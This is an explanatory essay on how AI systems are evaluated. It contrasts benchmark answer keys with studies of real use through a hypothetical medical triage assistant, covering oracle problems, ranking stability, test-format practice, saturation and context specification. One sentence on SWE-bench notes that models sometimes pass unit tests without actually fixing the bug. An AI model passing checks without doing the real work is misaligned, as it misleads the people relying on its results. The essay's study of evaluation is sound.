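# Testing AI systems against reference answers or in their context of use

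## What is compared with what in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation measures how an AI system behaves so that somebody can decide whether to release it, buy it, restrict it or send it back for more work. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses a slightly wider definition that includes the system's effects on society. The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Other evaluations record what happens when the intended users work with the system. Researchers disagree about how much to trust each kind, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing where the testers observe the system with what they judge it against.

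### One assistant, four tests

Suppose a health service is thinking of giving patients a chat assistant. The patient describes their symptoms, and the assistant advises them to go to the emergency department now, see a family doctor this week, or rest at home. Before signing the contract, the service wants to know whether the assistant is any good, and it receives four proposals for testing it.

The *exam* uses 300 short written cases, such as "woman of 58, pressure in the chest for forty minutes, feels sick". A panel of doctors agrees on the right level of urgency for each one. The testers give the assistant each case, and its score is the share of replies that match the panel's verdict.

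The *rating* uses the same 300 cases without the doctors' verdicts. Readers, some of them patients, score how helpful they find each reply on a scale from one to five.

For the *audit*, the doctors first turn their verdicts into a rule book that ties symptoms to a level of urgency. Real patients then consult the assistant at home, decide what to do and do it. The testers look up each patient's symptoms in the rule book and count the patients whose actions matched the rules.

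In the *follow-up*, the testers also study real patients at home, with no rule book. They stay in touch for a month and record who got worse, who spent a night in an emergency department though nothing was wrong, and who would use the assistant again. They need a comparison group too, because most people with a sore throat recover whatever a chatbot tells them. If the testers draw lots to decide who gets the assistant, the study becomes a randomised controlled trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes such trials as measuring the causal effect of access to AI, whereas a benchmark only checks outputs against a fixed test set. Drawing lots would work just as well in the audit.

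### Where the testers look, and what they judge by

In both the exam and the audit, the doctors' opinion determines what counts as success. Ranking these proposals by realism, from the exam at the bottom to the follow-up at the top, would obscure this similarity.

| | A reference standard settles what counts as success | Effects or acceptability settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Test set** | Exam: written cases and a doctors' key | Rating: written cases and readers' marks for helpfulness |
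| **Context of use** | Audit: real patients' decisions and the doctors' key | Follow-up: how real patients fare, and whether they would use the assistant again |

The two rows differ in where the behaviour comes from. A *context of use* consists of the users, inputs, tools, workflow and stakes involved when an organisation deploys a system. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) also include incentives, institutional norms and foreseeable variant uses. They distinguish between what testers can infer from a model's outputs alone and what testers must observe in deployment, which is roughly the difference between the two rows.

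The columns separate tests that have a *reference standard* from tests that don't. A reference standard is whatever a test treats as correct when it scores an output. The exam and the audit have one. The rating instead measures how people receive the system, and the follow-up measures what happens to them.

People tend to overlook the audit's cell, which combines real use with a reference standard. A study can have real patients with real worries and still repeat every mistake in the doctors' rule book. If the panel was too cautious about headaches and a patient sensibly stayed in bed, the audit counts that choice as wrong. The rating uses no reference standard, but its readers only mark replies to written cases and never use the assistant for an illness of their own. Because nobody in a written case can get better or worse, the rating can measure only whether replies are acceptable, not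 what effects they have. So readers can't tell from the phrase "real-world evaluation" what counted as success, or from "no answer key" whether anybody actually used the system.

The table simplifies practice. Burden and colleagues also treat the two questions as separate dimensions, but with more categories on each. For the source of tasks, they put samples that represent real usage between real operation and tasks that testers design. The health service, for example, could replay questions that patients typed last winter. The questions would be real, but nobody would act on the replies. For the yardstick, they put rubrics between an objective answer and a subjective opinion. A rubric might list the points that a good reply has to cover and leave a scorer to decide whether a given reply covers them. That is a reference standard with some opinion mixed in, and its exact position between the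 two depends on how much is left to the scorer.

### The test oracle problem

A reference standard can be, for example, an expert's verdict, a suite of tests that a program has to pass, or a proof checker (software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof). A standard that the testers fix before the test is an *answer key*. The panel's 300 verdicts, the rule book and unit tests (small automatic checks that programmers use to score code) are all answer keys. If another AI model supplies the standard, through its outputs, verdicts or structure, that model is a *reference model*. For instance, the health service might count a reply as right whenever it agrees with the reply of a larger, more expensive assistant.

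None of these is the *ground truth*, which is the fact itself, in this case how urgently the 58-year-old woman needed care. A reference standard is an attempt to record that fact, and it can be wrong. AI researchers often use "ground truth" to mean the answer key, which unfortunately makes it sound confused to ask whether the key is right.

Checking an output requires knowing what the right output would have been. Software testers call a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and they have worried for decades about the difficulty of getting one, which they call the *test oracle problem*. The right output is easy to determine when a program adds two small numbers, but when a program computes something nobody has computed before, the tester may have no way of knowing it short of redoing the program's work.

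Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give the standard formal treatment. Let G be an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and let D be the oracle that the tester actually has. For any behaviour *a*, each of them either accepts it or does not. D is sound if

D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*),

that is, if everything D accepts really is acceptable. D is complete if

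G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*),

that is, if D accepts everything that is acceptable. When soundness fails the result is a *false pass*: the test accepts behaviour that is unacceptable. When completeness fails the result is a *false fail*: the test rejects behaviour that is acceptable. In the exam, a false pass occurs if the panel has misread an early stroke as a migraine and the assistant makes the same mistake, so that the two agree and the assistant gets its mark. A false fail occurs if the key demands the emergency department and the assistant names an urgent-care clinic that would have treated the patient just as well.

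Barr and colleagues add that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that G cannot be obtained in all but the most trivial cases. The second point is the more awkward one for a tester, because nobody can work out how often D is wrong by comparing it with G, and the best available check is to compare it with a better D.

A test can pass a faulty program or fail a working one even when its expected answer is correct. Cem Kaner, who teaches software testing, gives an example of each in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, and credits the underlying argument to his colleague Doug Hoffman. In the first, a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 but takes ten hours, and a test that compares only the answers passes it. In the second, a printer does not produce a page within the expected minute because another computer has just sent it a long document, and the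 test fails the printer even though it worked correctly. Kaner concludes that an oracle helps a person decide whether a program passed but cannot replace that person's judgment.

Testers without a reference answer can use substitutes. One is the partial oracle, which rules out some wrong answers without knowing the right one. In Kaner's example, a tester who doesn't know the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 can still reject 7,000,000. Another is metamorphic testing, which uses known relations between answers. If a patient adds "and now I can't feel my left arm", the assistant's advice should not become less urgent, and a tester can check that without a doctor's verdict on the case. These checks catch some errors but miss others.

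Another substitute is a second program. The tester gives the same inputs to several systems that satisfy the same specification and treats any difference in their outputs as a sign of error. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) points out that separate implementations can contain the same error and so produce the same wrong output. A reference model has the same weakness. The 2022 paper also explains that the oracle problem is worse for machine learning than for ordinary software because a trained model's output has no specified value to compare it with, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Barr and colleagues observe that when none of these substitutes works, the final source of information is a human.

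The follow-up needs no list of right replies, but this only partly solves the problem. Every test has a *judge*, the person, program or model that decides whether an output or outcome is acceptable. In the exam, the judge can be a few lines of code that compare two labels. In the follow-up, somebody has to decide how many unnecessary nights in hospital are tolerable for each heart attack caught early, and code can't make that decision. The follow-up can produce false passes of its own. If the assistant tells a man with crushing chest pain to rest and he happens to be fine, the case counts as a good result. Such luck tends to even out with enough patients, but whether any test catches an error still depends on how often the error turns up in it and on whether the judge notices.

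### What the number measures

The exam, the rating and the audit yield *process measures*, which record how well someone or something carried out a task. The follow-up yields *outcome measures*, which record what happened to people or projects as a result. In medicine, these include deaths and complications; in software, they might include whether the project shipped and kept running. Outcomes are closer to what people care about, but they are slow to arrive and depend on much besides the assistant, such as a bad flu season or a shortage of ambulances. Process measures are quicker to collect and less affected by outside factors. They are useful to the extent that doing the task well, as the test measures it, leads to better outcomes.

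*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the quality that people claim it measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists two ways it can fail. First, a measure may cover only part of the quality. The exam's cases come from doctors, who put the important symptom in the first line, whereas a frightened patient may not mention it at all. Second, a measure may pick up something irrelevant, as the rating does if readers give high marks to fluent, sympathetic prose regardless of the advice. A high exam score may support the claim that "the assistant matches doctors on complete written summaries", but it does not support the claim that "the assistant is safe for our patients". The follow-up can also be misread. If patients did well because they ignored the assistant and called a sister who is a nurse, the outcome measure would be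 accurate, but it would not measure the quality of the assistant's medical advice.

The health service ultimately wants to know about *deployment fit*, meaning how well the system's behaviour serves its purpose in a given context of use. A system can be accurate and still fit poorly. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of a public-service chatbot whose information is accurate but comes in a format that people with disabilities cannot use. Fit also depends on where the system is used. An assistant that sends every doubtful case to hospital may suit a region with a half-empty emergency department but do serious damage in a city where patients already wait nine hours.

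### Capability and safety

Evaluations in any of the table's four cells can test either capability or safety. A *capability evaluation* measures what a system can do, while a *safety evaluation* measures what harm it could enable or cause. Testing whether the assistant can recognise sepsis from a description is a capability evaluation. Measuring how often it tells people with stroke symptoms to wait until Monday is a safety evaluation, and so is testing whether a determined user can get it to explain which common medicines are lethal in combination.

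The two overlap because some capabilities are themselves dangerous. A model that could help someone build a weapon is a safety concern even if it normally refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore distinguishes capabilities from propensities, the ways a model tends to behave, and treats both as things an evaluation has to assess. It describes the core goal of safety-focused evaluation as measuring risk.

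According to Burden and colleagues, people use the term "capability evaluations" loosely. Developers and regulators use it when they want to know whether a system is safe to release, and companies use it when they want to know whether a system can take over a task in their offices. Burden and colleagues find the same looseness in the European Union's AI Act, where "evaluation" refers in one article to measuring a model's capabilities and in another to identifying its risks. They also point out a major limitation of safety evaluations. A common method is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Red-teaming can show that a flaw exists, but failing to find one does not show that the system is safe.

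### The dispute

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a familiar exchange. A policy researcher complains that benchmark scores certify almost nothing about whether a system is fit for a real setting. A machine-learning researcher replies that benchmarks have driven a decade of progress and that the field would have nothing to guide it without them.

The exchange reflects two positions on how to test. The first is that testers should check outputs against known answers. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that metrics defined in advance remove the ambiguity of human judgement. The second is that testers should judge a system in its context of use. Holmes and colleagues argue that the usual evaluations often hide the operational realities that determine whether a deployment succeeds. The first position mainly concerns the columns of the table and the second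 its rows, so a study like the audit can partly satisfy both. Koyejo takes a third position, that no score is valid or invalid in itself and that testers should choose a test based on the decision it has to support and the consequences of a mistake.

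## The case for checking outputs against known answers

An AI researcher would find the exam the most familiar of the health service's four proposals. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, describes the method as one simple trick in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Evaluators split the data in two, let model builders do anything they like with the first part, and have them compete for the best ranking on the second. The method doesn't require anyone to agree on what intelligence is or understand how a model works inside.

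### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest scoring method is exact match. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, offers four options per question, and a short program looks for the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the letter in the key. Exact match needs questions with one short right answer and experts who can write them. That work is expensive, but marking costs almost nothing, so a tester can put every new model through the same questions for the price of the computing. Even here the marking can go wrong. A model that writes "so it must be the third option" may lose its mark because the program was looking for C. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how testers adjust these programs to catch such cases. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the companies that build the models.)

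Two programmers can fix the same bug in different ways, so testers of code run the program instead of comparing texts. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from real software projects, the model has to repair a bug, and a suite of unit tests is then run on the repaired software. The suite accepts any repair that passes, including one that the test author never thought of. The tester has to keep a working copy of each piece of software and its dependencies, which can be difficult. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models, infrastructure trouble limited it to 477 of the 500 problems. The suite also checks only what its author thought to check, and models sometimes pass without fixing the bug.

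A proof checker such as Lean can check a proof that no human has seen before, provided that the model writes it in a formal language. The checker is about as close to a sound oracle as a tester can get, but it is far from complete, since it rejects correct proofs written in ordinary English. Stating the theorem in the formal language takes the most work, and if that statement turns out slightly easier to prove than the intended one, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, hardly anyone has a formal statement to start from.

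Testers can score open-ended answers with expert rubrics, which add or deduct points for each criterion. The health service's doctors might give five points for sending the 58-year-old woman to the emergency department, two for telling her not to drive there herself and one for asking what medicines she takes, and deduct four for suggesting an antacid first. A reply that sends her to hospital and asks about her medicines but also recommends the antacid earns 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 points out of a possible 8. Unlike a multiple-choice key, a rubric can give credit for a partly good answer and penalise a dangerous addition to a correct one. However, experts have to write criteria for every case, and someone must then read every reply and decide whether "get seen soon" counts as sending her to hospital. Because the marking must be repeated for each new model, testers often give it to another model.

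### Results that others can repeat and dispute

If a tester publishes the questions, the answer key and the marking code, a rival can rerun the test and either get the same score or find out why not. Critics can also dispute a single answer. If cardiologists think the key is wrong about one case, everyone can examine that case. A report that a pilot "went well" can't be checked this way. Epoch AI publishes its task definitions for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and several other benchmarks, and plans to link each run to the exact version of the code that produced it. It found that the scores developers report on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs.

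Such results can also contradict what people hoped to find. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, describes a speech-recognition benchmark that the American defence research agency DARPA ran in 1987. The most advanced AI systems of the day could not beat statistical methods that people considered "dumb", and the embarrassment contributed to a long decline in interest and funding. Another benchmark, ImageNet, revived the field's fortunes in 2012, when an eight-layer neural network beat every other program at classifying photographs.

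Epoch AI has also produced some of the best evidence against the claim that scores are repeatable. When it varied the prompt's wording and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, one model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. This range is less serious than it seems, because a score of 77 per cent on 198 questions has a standard error of about three points, and Epoch AI reports that the differences were not statistically significant.

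Other choices affect scores far more. A model working as an agent, taking many steps with tools, runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and access to those tools. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI attributes the largest variation to the API provider, the company whose computers run the model. In the most striking case on Epoch AI's chart, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond through some of its many providers and under 40 per cent through others.

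The forty-point gap on identical questions is less damaging than it looks, because much of it came from broken connections. Some providers refused requests when traffic was heavy, returned empty replies or cut answers off halfway. For this experiment, Epoch AI counted an error as a wrong answer if it persisted after three retries, which it doesn't normally do when it publishes a score. A careful tester would notice most of these faults, though it would take some time.

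The objection does undermine the habit of picking the best model by comparing different companies' published scores. To compare models fairly, testers can run them all in one standard scaffold, but then they may underestimate what a model can do inside the best product built around it. Because such settings affect scores, repeating a result requires a much longer list of them than most people publish. Still, Epoch AI could trace the trouble to the providers because it kept the questions and the answer key fixed and changed one thing at a time. Without such a test, a hospital whose provider was cutting replies short might conclude that it had bought a bad assistant.

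### Errors that sound right

Suppose a parent asks an AI assistant how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. At the usual maximum of 15 milligrams per kilogram, a single dose is 180 milligrams. The assistant answers 400 milligrams, in a warm, well-organised paragraph that also mentions fluids and rest. The parent can't spot the mistake because they don't know the correct dose. Someone rating replies for helpfulness may well give it five out of five. If a pharmacist has written 180 milligrams into an answer key, checking the reply against the key reveals the mistake, and the same key can be used to test later models.

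Methodologists who favor exam-style tests think the main advantage of an answer key over user satisfaction is that it supplies knowledge the user lacks, which the tester has to obtain only once. But the key has to come from experts, who make mistakes, and there may soon be too few of them to ask about the hardest questions. Hardt's article for the Max Planck Institute calls this an existential problem for benchmarking, because researchers run out of ways to test models that are more capable than the people marking them. Proof checkers avoid part of this problem because they can verify a step that nobody knew in advance, but most questions patients ask can't be settled by proof.

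### Why the order of models may be enough

A buyer choosing between two assistants needs to know which is better, but doesn't need an exact score for either. A well-known experiment on ImageNet suggests that benchmarks rank systems much more reliably than they measure exact performance.

By the late 2010s, researchers had been competing on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade. They had repeatedly tuned their programs after checking the scores, so the programs may have adapted to those particular photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers through the same online marketplace to check the labels using the original instructions. They then tested a decade's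 worth of models on the 10,000 new images.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83 to 72 per cent, and Recht and colleagues put the loss at roughly five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that had won in 2012, came 64th on the old images and 64th on the new ones. A straight line describes the relation between the two scores well:

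new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes for the drop: chance, adaptation to the old images, and a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Chance could account for about one point with a sample of this size. Adaptation should have hurt the later models most, because their builders could draw on the longest history of tuning on the old images. Instead, each additional point on the old set corresponded to 1.11 additional points on the new one. The remaining explanation was difficulty, and when the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. Small decisions about which photographs to include had changed the scores by more than ten points but left the ranking nearly the same.

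The ranking was least stable at the top, where buyers tend to look. The first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, though their original scores, 82.9 and 82.5 per cent, had been too close to show which was better.

Hardt builds a general defence of benchmarks on results like these, though he concedes nearly everything to the critics. The abstract of his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), lists their complaints that benchmarks narrow research, encourage gaming, make machines look too good compared with people and transfer poorly to the real world. In the article he adds ethical objections and then writes, "All of this is true." Quanta Magazine quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and says he believes they are fundamentally broken but can be repaired.

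The mistake Hardt means is that researchers ignored the textbook rule that a test set stays informative only if the tester locks it away and uses it sparingly. They put their test sets on the internet, where builders downloaded them millions of times and tuned models against them for years. This should have made the scores worthless and stalled the field. Hardt argues that the field kept advancing because progress depended on the rankings of models, which held up. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of things such as frogs and trucks, as they do on ImageNet, and ImageNet's order carries over to many other image collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they got the same ranking. Hardt concludes that rankings,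 rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

The evidence is good, but it comes from programs that sort pictures into categories, and from a period when builders mostly trained them on the same pictures. Hardt himself argues that language models meet neither condition. They do many tasks, so testers combine many benchmarks into one ranking, and adding weaker models to that ranking can change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests out of three, and testers rank the models by their average place, which puts A ahead. If they then add two weak models that do badly on the first two tests but land between B and A on the third, A drops from second to fourth on the third test. B takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Language models also learn from huge and largely undisclosed collections of text, so nobody outside the company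 that built a model knows how well its training has prepared it for a given test.

### When some models have practised for the exam

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much it matters when builders prepare a model for the kind of test it will face. For example, a builder might include many multiple-choice questions in the training data because the tests are multiple choice. Unlike training on the actual test questions, this doesn't break the rules. It resembles a school setting its pupils a lot of past papers.

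They took 56 language models and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, around the time when developers began to describe such practices. The two benchmarks were MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which tests mathematical reasoning over several steps. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted the equation

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*,

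in which *A* is accuracy, *C* the computing power that went into training, *c* the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and *r* the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks and ran the tests again. The lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant.

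Two further experiments support their interpretation. In the first, the researchers gave the additional training to only some copies of the older models, and those copies outperformed the rest by roughly as much as the newer models had outperformed the older ones. In the second, they took two benchmarks on which the newer models had shown no unfair advantage, and the advantage appeared when they rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Practice with the format would explain this better than memorised answers would.

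This counts directly against the ranking defence. Harder photographs lowered every image classifier's accuracy by a similar amount, so the ranking held, but past test questions help only the models that have seen them. Koyejo therefore treats the ImageNet result as proof that rankings can hold on a new test, not as a general law. To his credit, Hardt helped produce the strongest evidence against his own argument.

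He has also worked on a way to make benchmarks rank models more consistently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76 per cent of pairs before the preparation and 88 per cent after it.

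The repair requires the right to retrain each model, which customers of closed commercial systems often lack. Zhang and colleagues also tested no model above 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The repair needs suitable practice material too. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that results on reasoning tasks depend heavily on which practice set the tester picks, and that experts would have to write one for clinical decisions at considerable expense. The paper proposes a version that needs no separate training set. A bigger problem for the health service is that equal preparation shows which model has the most potential, while the service is buying a finished assistant, including any test practice it has already had. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as they come remains useful for that purpose.

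### When every model gets nearly full marks

Comparison also fails when the best models all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has observed. They studied 60 text benchmarks and gave each a saturation index,

*S* = exp(−*R*²),

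where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. If the gap is small compared with the noise, *S* is close to 1. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and for 14 of those it was at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the noise. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the analysis, they replaced the number of questions in each test with its square root. For a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a best score of 92 per cent and a fifth-best score of 90, their method uses 100 questions and gives an *S* of 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the same two-point gap is nearly five standard errors wide and *S* is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues dropped the adjustment, the benchmarks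 stayed in much the same order, from most to least saturated, but only 18 per cent of them kept their category. Their comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. This is surprising, because nobody can practise on a hidden test set, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, as one would expect if noise is part of the problem.

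Saturation makes a benchmark less useful for ranking the leading models, but it does not weaken the other arguments for checking outputs against known answers, and it can help some buyers. If the test really measures whether an assistant can sort written cases by urgency, and five assistants all score 98 per cent, the health service can treat that requirement as met and choose by price. Akhtar and colleagues make the same allowance for benchmarks that measure what they are meant to measure.

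For researchers, the remedy is to write harder tests. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes the old approach as using text-only questions that are quick to do and easy to grade, and that human experts still answer better than AI systems. It calls this approach obsolete and suggests giving up one of these features at a time, which takes more time and money. Testers who give up easy grading lose some of what made answer keys attractive.

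### Testing before anyone is harmed

Using written cases, the health service can test its assistant on heart attack symptoms without putting patients at risk. The doctors can describe chest pain two hundred times, in every phrasing they can think of, and no patient who should be in hospital will stay at home because of a wrong answer. The follow-up can detect bad advice only after a patient has received it.

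This matters most to people who must decide before a system is in use. Koyejo points out that a company can run a pilot, watch what happens and change its mind, but a regulator often cannot. Many of a regulator's powers take effect only after something has gone wrong. To act earlier, it has to ask for standardised public evidence, and companies will then try to score well. Fixed answers suit that situation because the regulator can put the same questions to every company, and each company can contest the result.

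A regulator, however, needs to know whether a system is good enough, and a ranking does not show this because even the best system on the list may be dangerous. A pass mark depends on the scores themselves, which fell in the ImageNet experiment. A regulator who had set the pass mark at 80 per cent would have approved the best image classifier on the old photographs and refused it on the new ones.

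## The case for judging a system in its context of use

Before setting a pass mark, a regulator has to decide what the system must be good enough for. An assistant that helps a nurse sort a queue of patients may be unsafe for a parent alone with a feverish child, even though the software and its replies are the same. For this reason, people who want to judge systems in their context of use think the question "how good is this model?" is incomplete until somebody specifies the users, the setting and the job.

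### Adequacy for purpose

Philosophers of science have carefully developed this idea for simulations of storms, rivers and the climate. In *Model Evaluation*, Wendy Parker (2020) defends judging a simulation by its adequacy for purpose rather than by how closely it resembles the thing it represents. She distinguishes two senses of adequacy. A tool is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a context of use if people who use it in that type of situation are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of situation includes the users, their method and their circumstances.

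Parker's example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its developers want it to predict whether the water at particular places on the American coast will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The claim that the model is adequate applies when forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use it, following a set procedure, with the power on and in a climate like today's. For other users or another climate, somebody has to check again. The distinction between a single instance and a context of use also explains why lucky escapes shouldn't count as successes. The assistant that told a man with crushing chest pain to rest was adequate in that instance but not in the context, because some other men who get the same advice will die.

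Parker argues that the right way for a model to represent the world can itself depend on its users and their methods, which is a stronger claim than that usability matters as well as accuracy. She describes a forecasting model with a simplification that amplifies the usual errors in its starting data, making its forecasts too inaccurate to use. The same model might work well for people who estimate the starting data differently.

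The health service could meet the same problem. Suppose its assistant treats every pain as one notch worse than the patient reports. This habit lowers its score on the doctors' written cases. But it corrects for patients who play down their symptoms, so retraining the assistant to match the answer key would make it more dangerous for them. If such cases are common, a higher exam score can go with worse results at home, however good the key is. Parker's argument can't establish whether they are common, because that is an empirical question.

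Some scientists already evaluate models this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference abstract, reports that climate scientists gave some models from a recent generation less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. Parker defines adequacy for any tool, so the idea extends to AI, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) applies it to machine-learning models.

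### What a benchmark score leaves out

Raji, Bender and colleagues made a related complaint about machine learning in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They objected to treating success on a benchmark as progress towards a general ability to see or to understand language, because a benchmark contains only the pictures or questions that particular people collected. The title alludes to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world.

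Hardt's evidence on rankings addresses part of this, but a buyer can't learn from it whether any of the models is fit for a given job.

To see what researchers measure, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language and computer vision between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. In 175, the researchers used test data from the same distribution as the training data, which makes the test easier. Only 31 papers reported statistical significance, and 26 gave error bars. Hutchinson and colleagues found no analyses of fairness.

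This isn't necessarily bad research. Somebody who has invented a new way to train models wants to know whether it learns better than the old way, and a shared test set is a reasonable way to find out. Hutchinson and colleagues call such evaluations learner-centric. An application-centric evaluation is meant to predict what will happen when a model joins an existing arrangement of people and machines. Trouble starts when a buyer uses a score of the first kind to answer a question of the second. To get from "this assistant will do well here" to "this assistant matches the key on 90 per cent of cases", the health service has to make six assumptions:

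1. Only the direct consequences of using the assistant matter. How its makers obtained the training data does not.
2. The setting can be reduced to a question, a reply and a correct reply. Nobody needs to study what receptionists do once patients have a chatbot.
3. After the assistant has replied, the question no longer matters, so an error about a baby and an error about an adult go into the same total.
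4. Benefits and harms to different people fit on one scale.
5. All errors are equally bad. Sending a sore throat to hospital costs one mark, and so does keeping a heart attack at home.
6. The test cases resemble those that patients will bring.

The list shows how much a better test could fix. The health service can report results separately for babies, deduct more for missed heart attacks and collect cases from real patients, while still using a test set. Hutchinson and colleagues note that many sophisticated evaluations drop one or two of the assumptions and keep the rest. The second assumption is the hardest to fix by improving the test, because a test set does not include what people do with a system. The case for studying real use depends more on that assumption than on the others.

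In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call a system's immediate outputs its first-order effects, and the longer-term consequences of people using it second-order effects. For example, a patient who gets good advice from an AI assistant three times may describe the fourth illness carelessly, or stop phoning the doctor. That change isn't visible in any single reply, and a test set can't produce it because testers fix the inputs in advance, whereas a real patient's next message depends on the last reply and on how much the patient has come to trust the assistant. *Reality Check* is a position paper, so it gives good reasons to expect such effects but doesn't measure how large they are.

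### From a worry to a number

Critics can fairly complain that "context" is vague. Holmes and colleagues respond with a procedure, context specification, which turns people's worries into something an evaluator can observe. In their invented example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees needs controllers in 20 regions and is considering a tool that ranks the applicants. The tool includes a chatbot that human resources staff can question about each candidate.

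The evaluators begin by reading policies, process maps and the vendor's documents, and by interviewing the people who will choose the tool, use it or be affected by its results. Holmes and colleagues allow a language model to help with the documents, but they think evaluators usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to staff. One question is whether employees will rely on the tool too much and lose skills they need.

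The evaluators name this worry over-reliance and define it. Then they describe a linking mechanism, which is a plausible route from the system's behaviour through people's habits to an outcome. Here, the ranking determines which applications a screener sees first, and a screener with hundreds to read may simply accept the top names. The screener may also form an opinion from the chatbot's summary before opening the application. The evaluators therefore know to check how often screeners override the ranking and in which direction, whether they read the summary or the application first, and whether anybody records the overrides. A purely computational test won't reveal over-reliance that comes from a heavy workload.

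Holmes and colleagues stop there and say that these outputs are not final metrics, so the operator still has to turn them into metrics. The override rate is not enough on its own, because a rate of 2 per cent could mean either that screeners have stopped checking or that the ranking is excellent. To find out which, the operator could run a trial in which it places 50 made-up, plainly unsuitable applicants near the top of the lists. If screeners catch 45 of them on a quiet day and 20 on a busy one, the catch rate has fallen from 90 to 40 per cent, and the operator has a measure of over-reliance that it can track. This test of people at work still needs a small answer key, because somebody has to decide in advance which applicants are unsuitable.

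*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) makes context specification the first of six stages. Evaluators then plan the test, run it with a large and varied group of people, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers, and keep monitoring after release. They use what they learn from monitoring in the next round of context specification. In the paper's example, schools worry that teachers will defer to a classroom chatbot, so evaluators track how often teachers check AI-written quizzes against what pupils are supposed to learn, and compare this with quiz results and chat transcripts. *CIRCLE* also recommends recruiting people who don't use AI, because a colleague's use of a chatbot can change their work too.

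The classroom example is a vignette and the rail operator is hypothetical, so neither shows that an organisation makes better decisions after following this process. Reva Schwartz co-wrote *Reality Check*, the context-specification paper and *CIRCLE*, so the three papers are less independent than they might seem.

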